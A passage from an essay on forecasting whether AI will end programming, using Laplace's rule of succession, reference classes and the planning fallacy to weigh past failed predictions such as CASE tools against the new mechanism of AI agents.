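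The predictions were not independent. Fourth-generation languages, program generators and CASE tools all came from the same backlog in the same decade, and their sellers made much the same promise. Counting those three as one leaves four failures and a chance of 1 in 6. If all six failed for the same reason, they count as one failure, and the chance is 1 in 3.

Dependence among the earlier failures does not always help the new prediction, however. Suppose they all happened only because somebody still had to specify exactly what the software should do. If that obstacle remains, the seventh attempt will probably fail too, however few attempts came before it. The earlier failures are weak evidence if AI has removed the obstacle. To use invented figures, a forecaster might give a 60 percent chance that the obstacle remains, with a 2 percent chance of success if it does and a 40 percent chance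 if it doesn't. The total chance of success is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 40, or about 17 percent. That is close to Laplace's answer, but almost all of it depends on whether AI has removed the obstacle, and a forecaster cannot settle that by counting old predictions.

The choice of reference class matters just as much, because a sceptic and an enthusiast can each choose one that gives the answer they want. The economist James Bessen looked at 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, elevator operator. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 2 in 272, or less than 1 percent. The spreadsheet was at least a partial success for a different claim, that users will make their own software. Adding it to the list makes one success in seven attempts and gives the next attempt a 2 in 9 chance.

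Both sides can also choose whether to use a reference class at all. *Planning Fallacy* strongly recommends asking how long similar projects took, but only for people doing something "broadly similar" to earlier projects. Supporters of AI can reasonably say that programming with an AI agent is not broadly similar, because the agent does not need the exact instructions that earlier tools did. On this view, the record of CASE tools should not count against AI.

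Every generation of tools looked different to the people who made it. Kahneman and Tversky warned that knowing a case in detail makes it seem unique, and so hides what it has in common with others. A new mechanism is a good reason to expect a different outcome only if it affects whatever made the earlier predictions fail. The new mechanism clearly affects the difficulty of writing code. It is less clear that it affects people's willingness to maintain their own tools, or the tendency of cheaper programming to increase demand for programs, and these contributed as much to the earlier failures as the quality of the tools did.

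A run of failures also comes before every late success. If each year from 1958 to 1996 counts as a failed attempt to build a chess champion, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 41 chance of success in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The rising ratings of chess programs were a much better guide than the number of failed years.

Failed predictions are mostly evidence about the people who make them. Enthusiasts have announced the end of programming in every decade since the 1950s, so a new announcement adds little by itself, but the past failures don't make the end of programming any less likely. Forecasters should still take direct evidence seriously, which in 2026 means looking at what AI systems do when people give them real work.
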